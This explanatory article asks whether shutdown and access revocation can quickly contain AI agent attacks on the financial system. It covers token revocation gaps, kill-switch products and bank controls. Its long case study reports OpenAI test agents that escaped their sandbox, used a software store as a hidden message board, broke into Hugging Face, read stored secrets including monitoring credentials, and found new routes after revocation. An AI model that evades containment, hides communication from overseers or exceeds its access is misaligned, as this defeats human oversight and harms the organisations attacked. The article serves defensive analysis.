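# Could an AI agent's attack on the financial system be contained quickly? Shutdown and access revocation as a backstop

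## What does it mean to say the attack would be contained quickly?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, data and permissions so that it can take a series of actions with little or no human direction. Banks, traders, private customers and criminals have begun to use such agents. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors threats to the financial system. He has told the G20's finance ministers that AI's effect on cyber risk is now the most immediate of those threats. According to The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, the reasoning is mainly economic, since AI can change the speed, scale and cost of an attack.

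A common answer to such warnings is that somebody would switch the agent off, or cancel its access, before the harm grew large. Shutdown means stopping the agent or its model from running. Access revocation means cancelling the credentials, accounts or connections the agent uses, whether or not it keeps running. People who give this answer treat the two measures as a backstop for when earlier safeguards have failed. They expect the measures to contain the attack, which means stopping it from doing further harm. Containment does not include removing the cause of the attack or repairing the damage.

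The argument for the backstop is good. An agent needs a computer to run on, and somebody owns or rents that computer. To move money, it also needs an account and a credential (a password, key or token that proves a right of access), both issued by some institution. People therefore control everything the agent needs, and taking away any one of those things should end the attack. Financial firms also have long practice at this. They and the operators of financial infrastructure deal with most incidents themselves and contain most cyber attacks, as the economist Jon Danielsson (2026) notes in his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*.

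Some banks are already preparing to use these controls on their own agents. Industry sources told Reuters that several large and mid-sized U.S. banks had tightened their rules after experimental OpenAI models escaped a test and got into systems at the AI company Hugging Face (*Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards*, 2026). The banks are limiting how long an agent can work, keeping passwords out of its reach and restricting which systems it can enter. They are also planning how to keep operations running if they have to shut an agent down.

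Even with humans in control of the inputs, containing an attack quickly requires someone to notice it while it is under way and know which computer or credential to cut off. The person who controls that input has to be willing to cut it off, and doing so has to affect every copy of the agent. The target also has to be able to bear the money lost up to that point.

### How an agent is put together

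An AI agent is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that a company sets through training and that turns one piece of text into another. The model cannot move money by itself. A second program, which engineers often call a harness, sends the model a description of the task and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to use a tool, such as a web browser or a bank's programming interface, the harness carries out the request and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the task is done or someone interrupts it.

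The harness and the model often run on different computers with different owners. The developer is the company that trains the model, and it often serves the model to customers over the internet from its own machines. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a particular agent and sets its permissions, perhaps from a laptop or a rented server. The target is the bank, exchange or payment system that the agent acts on. In a single theft, these three parties may be in three different countries and have no contract with one another.

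How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it can reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists three relevant features of an agent's surroundings: how critical the connected systems are (financial systems are among the critical ones), what channels and resources the agent has, and which actions it has permission to take, such as starting a financial transaction.

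Products already on sale differ widely on that last point. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) describes a German bank, Scalable Capital, that lets customers place trades through AI assistants. The customer must approve each trade, and the assistant cannot make payments or withdraw money. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can receive balances and transaction records through an intermediary called Plaid. A customer who gives an agent their bank password gives it much wider powers, and the agent's login may look to the bank like the customer's own.

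### How money moves

A payment goes through three stages. First, the payer, or an agent holding the payer's credentials, sends an instruction to the payer's bank, which checks the credentials and the balance. Then, in clearing, the banks or a clearing house between them exchange and match instructions and work out who owes what to whom. Finally, in settlement, the money moves from one bank to the other, usually between accounts that both hold at the central bank. Some systems settle each payment individually within seconds. Others collect payments for hours, offset those going in opposite directions, and settle only the difference. Share trades go through similar stages, with shares moving one way and cash the other. In the United States, they normally settle one business day after the trade.

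A bank can refuse an instruction that it has not yet carried out. Once a payment or trade reaches settlement finality, nobody can reverse it without the recipient's consent or a legal order. Cutting off the agent after that point stops further payments but does not undo those already settled. A twenty-minute delay can therefore be harmless in a system that settles overnight but expensive in one that settles in seconds.

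### Four kinds of attack

In a theft, containment means that no more money or data leaves. Hong reports a case from a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. Shutting down all three agents would have protected the next victim, but the copied card numbers would have stayed usable until the issuing banks cancelled the cards.

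Disruption of infrastructure is different because the harm can continue after the attacker is locked out. Suppose an agent corrupts the records of a payment system. Locking it out stops further corruption, but nobody can make payments through the system until engineers restore the records. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks whether key firms should be able to rebuild compromised core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. For this kind of attack, a claim of quick containment that counts only the lockout leaves out most of the harm, which lasts until the system is working again.

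Market manipulation works by changing how other people trade. An agent might place and cancel orders to give a false picture of demand, or spread a false report about a bank whose shares it has bet against. An exchange can cancel the agent's open orders in moments, but by then other traders have bought and sold at the false prices, and some of them may have to sell more to cover their losses.

The remaining kind involves no intruder. An agent does harm while carrying out a legitimate task. Mills (2026), in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, mentions one economist's suggestion that agents could cause a bank run by moving household cash into accounts that pay more interest, as their users wanted. Breeden raises a similar worry about trading, where agents that respond alike to the same trigger could make prices swing harder in a crisis. Containment then means changing the behaviour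 of many authorised agents at once, and there is no stolen credential to cancel.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to treating such agents as attackers and has called it "irresponsible" to conflate activity that users have authorised with cyberattacks. Sacks is right about intent, and intent affects who may cut the agent off. But a bank that loses its deposits in an afternoon is in the same trouble whether or not users authorised the agent's activity.

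### Whose wishes the agent is following

An agent directed by a criminal calls for a different response than one acting against its operator's wishes, though both may send identical instructions to a bank. A company whose own agent goes wrong wants it stopped and can help the defenders, because it knows which machine the agent runs on and which credentials it holds. A criminal operator hides this information and can restart the agent on another machine with other credentials. The defenders then have to rely on what the target, the developer or the hosting company can shut off.

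Customers' agents fall somewhere in between. Mills reports that banks are seeing unvetted agents, mostly because customers hand over their login details, and that some of these agents appear to have taken actions independent of users' prompts. In the same article, the banks say they have seen no rogue agent activity and no evidence of a hack affecting customer funds or accounts. Both statements can be true only if "rogue" excludes an agent that a customer let in and that then went beyond the customer's instructions.

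"Loss of control" has a narrower meaning than an agent departing from its instructions, though people often use the term for any such case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for scenarios in which nobody any longer controls a system, or a group of systems, and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has no such condition about cost and refers to risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

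Under the stricter definition, a criminal's agent that empties a thousand accounts does not count as a loss of control if the criminal can still command it. Neither does a faulty trading agent that its operator stops after ten minutes of heavy losses. Quick containment can therefore fail badly even when someone still controls the agent. A deliberate release can also become a loss of control if the person responsible cannot recall the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists deliberate releases of highly agentic systems as a possible route to loss of control.

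Researchers disagree about how likely the strict version is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the systems of its time lacked the necessary capabilities, but it drew on evidence from before December 2025. In June 2026, Breeden pointed out that the length of the software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and every four by 2024, and that the pace might have increased again since. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but still recommends that institutions monitor the capabilities that could lead to them. Most of the financial attacks described above do not require such an extreme scenario.

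### The steps of containment and what each one costs

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to a catastrophic AI incident into detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat, and recovery. This order is close to the one the U.S. standards agency NIST recommends for computer-security incidents. Gruetzemacher separates containment from removal because the attack could resume if responders lifted a block while the threat survived, for example as a dormant copy of the agent on another machine.

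For an attack on a financial target it helps to divide the time before the cut-off more finely. Someone must detect that something is wrong. Someone must then attribute the attack, which means working out which system is carrying it out and who runs it. A person with authority has to decide to act, and engineers have to make the cut. Recovery follows. A rough formula puts a price on the delays:

net loss = rate of loss × (detection time + attribution time + decision time + cut-off time) + knock-on losses − recoveries

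Knock-on losses are losses the attack causes elsewhere, such as through forced sales or customers withdrawing deposits. Recoveries are sums the victims get back.

In a hypothetical attack, an agent drains $5 million a minute from a group of banks. Staff need 20 minutes to notice, 10 to work out what is doing it, 30 to agree on a response and 5 to carry it out. The banks lose $325 million over those 65 minutes, before knock-on losses and recoveries, including $150 million while staff agree on a response. A perfect kill switch, a control prepared in advance that stops the agent at one command, would remove only the last five minutes and save $25 million.

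The formula assumes a steady rate of loss, but the rate can change during a real attack. If the hypothetical agent began by causing losses of $5 million a minute but kept taking over new accounts, so that the rate doubled every 20 minutes, losses over the same 65 minutes would be about $1.2 billion. Transfer limits and empty accounts can slow the losses. A disruption may also cause little loss in its first hour but large losses by the end of the day, when firms miss payments they owe one another.

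An attack is contained quickly if it is stopped before the target loses more than it can absorb. The time available is that maximum loss divided by the rate of loss, so it varies from attack to attack. A bank that could survive losing $500 million would have 100 minutes if it lost $5 million a minute, and ten minutes if it lost $50 million a minute.

A target can sometimes skip the attribution step. JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from customer accounts, and a spokesperson told Hong that when the bank detects one trying to get in with a customer's banking credentials, "we do not allow it". The bank can block this activity without knowing which model is at work, who trained it or who runs it. In the invented example, skipping attribution would save ten minutes and $50 million.

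The target can block an attack only on channels it controls, and only if it can tell the harmful activity from ordinary business. A block that is too broad also shuts out customers, which may make managers slower to order it. Meta is developing a standard by which personal agents would identify themselves to the companies they deal with. That should make legitimate agents easier to recognize, but a thief has no reason to adopt the standard. A block at one bank also doesn't stop the agent from trying the next, so attribution still matters for ending an attack on many targets.

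### How far opinions differ

President Donald Trump has put the optimistic view bluntly. Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes him as saying that we "always have something to stop them" and imagining "a little gear" for dealing with a robot one dislikes. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, seems to take the opposite view. "You can't stop it," Dimon said in Chicago in October 2026, according to Mills. "You just have to, like, manage the hell out of it."

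Trump was talking about a single misbehaving machine, while Dimon meant AI as a technology. Even if nobody can halt the spread of AI, a bank may still be able to lock one agent out of one account, as Dimon's own bank tries to do.

Trump's picture of a single device is harder to defend. Axios points out that no actual red button exists. A company can turn off an individual server, but a powerful AI system runs across many computers and has no single off switch. Companies are therefore building several layers of controls, some to detect suspicious behaviour, some to stop the agent and some to shut down the resources it needs to run. Researchers do not yet know whether those layers would stop a system designed to evade them.

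## What can be switched off, by whom, and how fast?

Different people control the things an agent needs, so it can be cut off in several places, though each cutoff leaves something running. The last place is the target's gateway, a checkpoint that accepts or refuses each request before it reaches the systems behind it.

| Cut-off point | Who holds the switch | What delays it | What else it stops | What survives it |
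|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process or session | The operator, or the company hosting the agent | Finding every running copy | Legitimate work the agent had half finished | Credentials, scheduled jobs, instructions already sent, copies on other machines |
| Credentials | The organisation that issued them | Tokens that work until they expire; credentials nobody has listed | People and programs sharing the same credential | The running agent and any other credentials it holds |
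| Account with the developer | The developer; the operator can also close its own account | Matching the attack to an account | Every other agent and employee using the account | Agents using another account or another company's model |
| The model as a whole | The developer and any cloud company serving the model | The cost of cutting off every customer | All other uses of the model | Copies outside the developer's control, other models, scripts already running |
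| Rented computers | The hosting company, or the customer renting them | Getting a report to the right company and convincing its staff | Other programs on the same machines | Copies elsewhere, stolen credentials |
| Network connection | Network staff at either end, or an internet provider | Finding the addresses in use | Ordinary traffic on the same route | The process, which may find another route |
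| The target's gateway | The target | Telling the attack from ordinary business | Customers whose activity looks similar | The agent, instructions already accepted, attacks on other targets |

Giving the order usually takes seconds, and most of the delay comes from finding out what to switch off and reaching the person who can do it. Microsoft's *Stop a session*, a reference page for programmers who use the company's hosted agents, describes a single command that ends one session of one agent. The sender has to supply the agent's name and the session's identifier. A company can look these up if its own agent goes wrong, but a bank under attack from a stranger's agent can't, and it would have no right to send the command anyway.

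The developer can close one customer's account without knowing where the harness is running. But its staff can see only requests to the model, not the bank's losses, so the bank has to give them something that identifies the account, such as the exact time of a transfer or a distinctive piece of text. Withdrawing the whole model avoids that search but cuts off every customer, including any defenders who rely on it. According to Axios, OpenAI's staff must now pause suspicious activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

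A hosting company can halt a machine without the developer's help, which matters most when the model runs on that machine too. Disconnecting the machine from the network is also quick, but the process keeps running and can still act on anything it can still reach.

The target can block an agent at its own gateway without anyone's cooperation, but it must first recognise the attack. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that five large U.S. banks have restricted or blocked outside agents because they struggle to distinguish what a customer authorised from what a rogue agent did. Some agents make this harder by operating a web browser as a person would. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes login standards, says these agents bypass the controls companies place on programming interfaces. If a bank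 cancels the login such an agent uses, it also locks out the customer.

No single cutoff is complete, so responders normally need several. It makes sense to block the agent at the target first, because the money leaves from there, and then to revoke its credentials and stop its process. If responders stop only the process, a new copy can start with the same credentials. Deleting the machine too early may destroy the record of which other credentials the agent had found.

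### How a revoked token can keep working

When an organisation revokes a credential, it records that the credential is no longer valid. How soon this takes effect depends on how the services that accept the credential check it. Many agents use an access token, a short piece of data that gives its holder limited rights for a limited time. It works like this:

1. The agent's software proves its identity to an authorisation server, for example with a secret key or through a login by the user it works for.
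2. The server issues a token containing the name of the issuer, the identity of the holder, the service that may accept it and the time it expires. The server adds a digital signature that nobody can produce without its private key.
3. The agent's software attaches the token to each request it sends to the service.
4. The service checks the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time. If they are in order and the token covers the action, it carries out the request.

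The service doesn't contact the authorisation server in the last step, so only that server has a record of a revocation. The token's signature is still genuine, so the service keeps accepting the token until it expires.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for federal agencies and their cloud providers, acknowledges that their systems cannot always revoke tokens everywhere at once. It generally recommends that tokens last no more than an hour. A single login can also produce many tokens for different services, and the draft says revoking them all can be "extremely complicated if not technically impossible".

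The delay is shorter if the service checks the login's status on a central server for every request. An administrator then changes one record, and the next request fails. Galluzzo and Regenscheid explain that engineers have historically avoided this in large, spread-out systems because the constant lookups slow the systems down, and that it rarely works between organisations. Its limited use between organisations matters in finance because an agent often uses one company's credentials in another company's systems.

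The issuer can compromise between the two designs by making tokens expire sooner, publishing a list of revoked tokens for services to check, or notifying services when it revokes one. It can also pair a short-lived access token with a longer-lasting refresh token, which the agent's software exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. If the issuer revokes the refresh token, the agent loses access when its current access token expires.

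### One hour against one call

Suppose an agent obtains a one-hour token at 10:00 and uses it to move $5 million a minute out of a bank, in equal payments one second apart. The bank notices and revokes the token at 10:10, after losing $50 million. If the payment service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, payments continue until 11:00 and the bank loses another $250 million. If the service checks a central record on every call, payments stop and the bank loses at most one more, of about $83,000.

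After revocation, the bank keeps losing money until the token expires. If revocation comes at a random moment, half of the token's life remains on average. At $5 million a minute, the bank would lose an average of $150 million with an hour-long token, and at most $300 million. With a five-minute token, it would lose an average of $12.5 million, and at most $25 million. Some services save each answer from the central server for a short time to reduce traffic. If they saved it for a minute, the bank could lose up to $5 million after revocation.

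These figures assume that the bank also revokes the refresh token. If staff forget to, the agent gets a new access token at 11:00 and keeps making payments.

South argues that expiry times work poorly for fast agents, which can do a great deal in a few minutes, and proposes limiting the number of operations instead. If a token allowed 20 payments of up to $10,000 each, the bank could lose no more than $200,000 on it. The issuer would also have to limit how many such tokens the agent could collect. Unlike faster revocation, these limits also restrict losses that occur before anyone detects the attack.

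### Credentials that nobody has listed

Revoking the credential an agent was known to use achieves little if the agent has another. It may have read a password in a configuration file, copied an employee's token, or used administrator rights to create a new account. The issuer can look up the credentials it gave the agent, but investigators have to find any others by searching logs and account lists.

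Many companies would struggle with that search. Orchid Security found that two-thirds of the accounts belonging to programs sit inside individual applications, beyond the reach of standard identity tools, according to SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026). Orchid sells a product for finding such accounts, so it has a commercial interest in the figure. But if the figure is even roughly right, an administrator who disables an agent in the company's central directory may leave much of its access intact.

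An AI agent that stole the key used to sign tokens could create new ones at will, as human intruders did in two cases described by Galluzzo and Regenscheid. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, discovered in December 2020, attackers forged signed statements of identity to get past multi-factor login checks. In the other, intruders used a stolen signing key to take more than 60,000 emails from a single agency.

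The issuer has no record of a forged token, so it cannot revoke that token individually and has to withdraw the signing key. Once services update their lists of trusted keys, every token signed with that key stops working, and legitimate users and programs have to log in again.

Some systems reduce the danger from copied tokens by tying each token to a secret held on one device, so that a copy fails elsewhere. South notes that FAPI requires this. FAPI is a set of security rules for interfaces that handle transactions such as bank transfers and securities trades. Tying the token to a device does not help if the agent runs on the device that holds the secret.

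South also distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity. An agent whose credentials have been revoked may still be registered at other companies, which could let someone reactivate it later. Removing the identity means deleting it at its source and making sure every connected system deletes it too.

### Telling an agent to stop

An operator can also type "stop". The harness adds the message to the model's input, and the model has to produce a reply that ends the task. This can fail even if the model doesn't resist shutdown. The harness may hold the message back until a long tool call has finished. The model may apply the instruction to only one step, or it may follow contrary instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page.

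A control outside the agent works no matter what the model writes. The operating system can end the process, or a gateway can refuse the next request. South recommends using infrastructure separate from the agent both to decide whether an action is allowed and to enforce that decision. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) likewise calls for controls "at the point of execution", where an agent's request becomes an action.

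An agent with administrator rights over the machine that runs its kill switch may be able to disable the switch, perhaps by accident while changing other settings. An outside control should therefore run on a separate system, under credentials the agent does not hold.

### Work that outlives the process

Shutting down an agent does not withdraw the instructions it has already sent. Suppose an agent submits a file of payments at noon for a bank to carry out at 5 p.m. If the operator shuts the agent down at 1 p.m., the file stays in the bank's queue, and someone at the bank has to cancel it. An order waiting at an exchange for a certain price also stays in place. Trading firms have kill switches that can cancel such orders, but shutting down the agent does not necessarily trigger one.

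Scheduled jobs cause a similar problem. An agent may have set up a small program that runs every night, or a rule that acts whenever an invoice arrives. Notion's *Update agent status* explains that when an administrator disables a Notion agent, its triggers stop firing. Notion can do this because it runs both the agent and the triggers. If the agent has placed a job on another company's server, somebody has to find and delete it there. A job that runs a fixed script will also keep working after the agent loses access to its model, because the script doesn't use the model.

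Agents can also start other agents. A main agent may divide a task among sub-agents and give each its own token with narrower rights. In some systems it can create these tokens without contacting the original issuer, which saves time but leaves the issuer without a list of them. South calls revocation in such systems a "largely unsolved" problem, because a user who cancels the main agent's access has no clear and immediate way to cancel the sub-agents' access. Revocation is simpler if each sub-agent has to get its token from a central server, but every hand-over then takes longer. A newer standard, the Shared Signals Framework, lets organisations send one another security alerts almost in real time, but each recipient has to support the standard and act on the alert.

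Official guidance specific to agents is at an early stage. NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), includes questions for the public about issuing, updating and revoking agents' keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a November talk on NIST's next steps. Industry guidance is somewhat further along. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) works through the example of an invoice-processing agent, including how to monitor it and revoke its access, and treats gateways as the boundary where companies enforce their rules.

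### Kill switches on sale

Several companies now sell kill switches for agents. What a product can stop depends on where it interrupts the agent, and most of the evidence on how well these products work comes from the companies that sell them.

The security company CrowdStrike released an AI kill switch on November 3, 2026. It blocks an agent's route to its model at a gateway, so the agent's harness can no longer get replies. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that controls over identities, cloud systems, browsers and the computers agents run on were still to come. *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) reports that the tool also blocks agents from relaunching and cuts off their access to the company network. EconoTimes' account fits better with CrowdStrike's product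 page, *Falcon Guardian AIDR*, which describes cutting off access to chosen models and lists blocking by type of agent as "coming soon". Until blocking by type is available, a cut may also stop healthy agents that use the same model through the same gateway.

The CrowdStrike switch also needs a person to decide to use it, as Subin notes. The product is very new. In September, a CrowdStrike representative told SiliconANGLE that the company did not yet have the kind of kill switch customers might expect.

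MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, also acts mainly on the connection between an agent and its model. It says customers can stop a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft argues that most platforms can stop an agent only by taking down the environment it runs in, which takes several minutes and stops the healthy agents there too. It also says customers can undo a mistaken stop in seconds. If so, staff have less reason to hesitate over an ambiguous alert, which may shorten the time to decide as well as the time to cut off the agent.

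MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a kill switch that works only on gateways where the customer has installed the kill-switch policy, one by one. MuleSoft's marketing, however, promises that a stop will block every path to a model at once. The customer must also register each agent in advance, and the identifier has to match exactly. The system therefore does not cover an unregistered agent, or one that reaches its model by another route. The software flags suspicious behaviour, but a person must decide whether to quarantine the agent.

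Blocking an agent's tools is more direct than blocking its model, because the agent acts through its tools. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a switch that rejects every tool call passing through a customer's gateway. Sessions already open fail at their next request. The switch applies to the whole organisation, so it also stops work by employees who use the same gateway. It cannot stop tool calls that bypass the gateway.

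Other products disable the agent's identity, but its existing tokens can keep working. Okta, a major supplier of login systems, tells administrators to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. Even then, existing tokens work until they expire unless someone revokes them separately. Okta plans automatic triggers but did not offer them when it wrote these instructions. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* describes another product's "permanent kill switch", which also leaves existing tokens valid until they expire.

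Simpler tools can have an even narrower reach. According to the documentation for one programming kit, *Kill Switch*, the stop command works only within a single process. If a customer runs the same agent on ten servers, stopping it on one leaves it running on the other nine.

A bank could use most of these products to stop an agent it runs itself. They are much less useful against an outsider's agent, because a criminal has no reason to register it or route its traffic through the bank's software.

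### What banks are doing with their own agents

Banks' in-house agents are the easiest to switch off, because the bank is both operator and target. Reuters reported in November 2026 that several banks had set up internal teams to examine their systems after the Hugging Face breach. Besides the limits on running time and passwords described earlier, some banks are separating agents from critical systems and test environments from live ones. They are also bringing agents into the programmes that manage employees' access, which should give administrators one place to disable an agent. One source said the breach had made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models.

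The limit on running time is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. However, after an agent stops automatically at 30 minutes, its queued payments and scheduled jobs may carry on. Separation and narrow permissions slow losses while the agent is running. Backup plans make a shutdown less disruptive, so staff can order one on weaker evidence. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and gave no figures for how quickly any bank can stop an agent.

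JPMorganChase says it applies light controls to agents that can only read information within a confined system. It applies its strictest controls to agents that process material from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive data and can act on outside systems. An agent that pays invoices could easily meet all three conditions, since it reads documents from strangers, sees account details and sends money.

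Banks can test such controls by running drills. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, told Daly that auditors should test an agent's whole sequence of actions, including unexpected paths, because checks on individual steps are not enough. Dimitriadis also recommends reassessing controls when a company changes the agent's model, tools, instructions or powers. A realistic kill-switch drill would start with an agent that has already queued a payment, scheduled a job and launched a sub-agent. Staff would then time how long all three took to stop.

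## How long did it take to stop AI agents that broke into real systems?

The best-documented case of people stopping runaway AI agents happened outside finance. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was much better placed to stop them than a bank facing a stranger's agent, because it had trained the models, was running the agents in its own research environment and did not want them to attack anybody. It still did not begin stopping them until more than eight days after the break-in started.

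Most of the dates for events inside OpenAI come from a technical report the company published on August 26. Outsiders have checked only part of what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not try to confirm OpenAI's report. Hugging Face reconstructed events on its own side from logs.

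### From the first message to the first cut-off

On May 12, during a training run, an agent could not find a file that its task required. It left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI had provided the store for installing software, not for communication between agents. Other agents found the note and left their own, and agents gradually began using the store as a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the store to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

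On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

The response began only after the agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and signs that an intruder had gained administrator control. They opened a security incident at 19:50 (all times are Universal Time), took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

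### From the restart to the disclosure

OpenAI rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions, reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed its security tests on July 7. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Agents got back onto the internet at 00:06 on July 8.

At 04:38 on July 11, a Saturday, agents extracted internal data from the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. They later ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. The last action Hugging Face's investigators recovered was at 14:14 on July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that this was after the company's security team had cut off network access.

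Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. On July 19 at 12:03, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. At 17:37, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised during this exchange that its own agents were responsible. The company publicly acknowledged their responsibility on July 21.

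The two companies' timestamps give the following delays.

| From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First message, May 12 | OpenAI opens a security incident, July 5 | 54 days |
| First unauthorised internet access, May 26 | OpenAI opens a security incident, July 5 | 40 days |
| Alert about the research network, June 27 | OpenAI revokes the agents' credentials, July 5 | 8 days |
| Rebuilt store comes online, July 6 | Agents regain internet access, July 8 | 47 hours |
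| Agents regain internet access, July 8 | Break-in at Hugging Face, July 11 | 3 days 5 hours |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 11 | Last recorded action there, July 13 | 58 hours |
| Last recorded action at Hugging Face, July 13 | Alert at OpenAI, July 19 | 5 days 22 hours |
| Alert at OpenAI, July 19 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, July 19 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 11 | OpenAI links it to its own agents, July 20 | 9 days |

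Responders spent very little of the 54 days operating the controls, so a faster kill switch would have made almost no difference to the total. On July 5 and 6, they took the store offline, revoked the credentials and brought a rebuilt version online less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. The weeks before that were spent noticing the activity and deciding whether it mattered.

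### Where the accounts differ

The least certain figure is how long Hugging Face took to notice the intruder. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on July 11, within hours of the break-in. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That suggests July 12 or 13, in which case Hugging Face took most of the 58 hours to notice the intruder, then cut it off fairly quickly.

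The later date fits better with the rest of the evidence. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the company failed to connect them or raise their priority at the time. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Accounts also differ on what OpenAI knew. In Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), people familiar with the investigation said staff found signs of the escape in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19, and that the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around July 20. OpenAI's report puts its first contact on July 17, but that was a customer's enquiry, so both accounts may be right. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies"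 but did not identify them. Willison, working from a talk OpenAI gave in August, puts the first revocation on July 4 instead of July 5. None of these differences changes the order of events.

### The target did not need to know whose agents they were

Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, removed the intruder from its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When it announced this on July 16, it did not know which model had powered the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that, as of July 20, the company had not publicly attributed the breach to anyone. Hugging Face had shut the agents out a week before their developer knew its agents were responsible. For a bank, this is the most encouraging part of the incident, because Hugging Face stopped a real attack without first identifying who was behind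 it.

Hugging Face's defenders had some luck, however, because many of the agents' runs ended without anyone intervening. Wijk and colleagues found that these runs, including those of all the central coordinators they had identified, had ended by the morning of July 12. According to noze's figures, recorded actions fell from 7,677 on July 11 to 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. If a hostile operator had kept launching new agents, activity might not have fallen before Hugging Face cut off access.

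The agents also persisted when blocked. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's engineers, who found that the agent switched to another channel when one was blocked and repeatedly returned to earlier leads. It rebuilt its tools each time one of its short-lived working environments ended. Blocking one address or account probably would not have stopped it.

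Shutting the agents out of Hugging Face did not stop agents running at OpenAI. On July 19, nearly six days later, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that these included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that OpenAI had said in July that its models also broke into four accounts on four services run by other companies.

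Identifying the source of the break-in sooner could have prevented some of this. When the two companies shared their findings on July 20, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. It is not clear how long Hugging Face had known this. But each company had part of the information needed to identify the source, and they made the connection only because OpenAI asked for some credentials to be cancelled.

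### Why the first revocation did not last

On July 5, OpenAI preserved the evidence, revoked the credentials, closed the known routes and restricted what agents could request from the store, all steps that most incident plans would recommend. After the rebuilt store came online, a few early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. But less than two days after the rebuild, agents were back on the internet by a different route.

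OpenAI had removed the agents' means of access but kept the tasks that had led them to seek it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model has ever solved. Some of the 198 may be impossible, and together they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When the tests resumed on July 7, agents faced the same tasks and again looked for ways around them.

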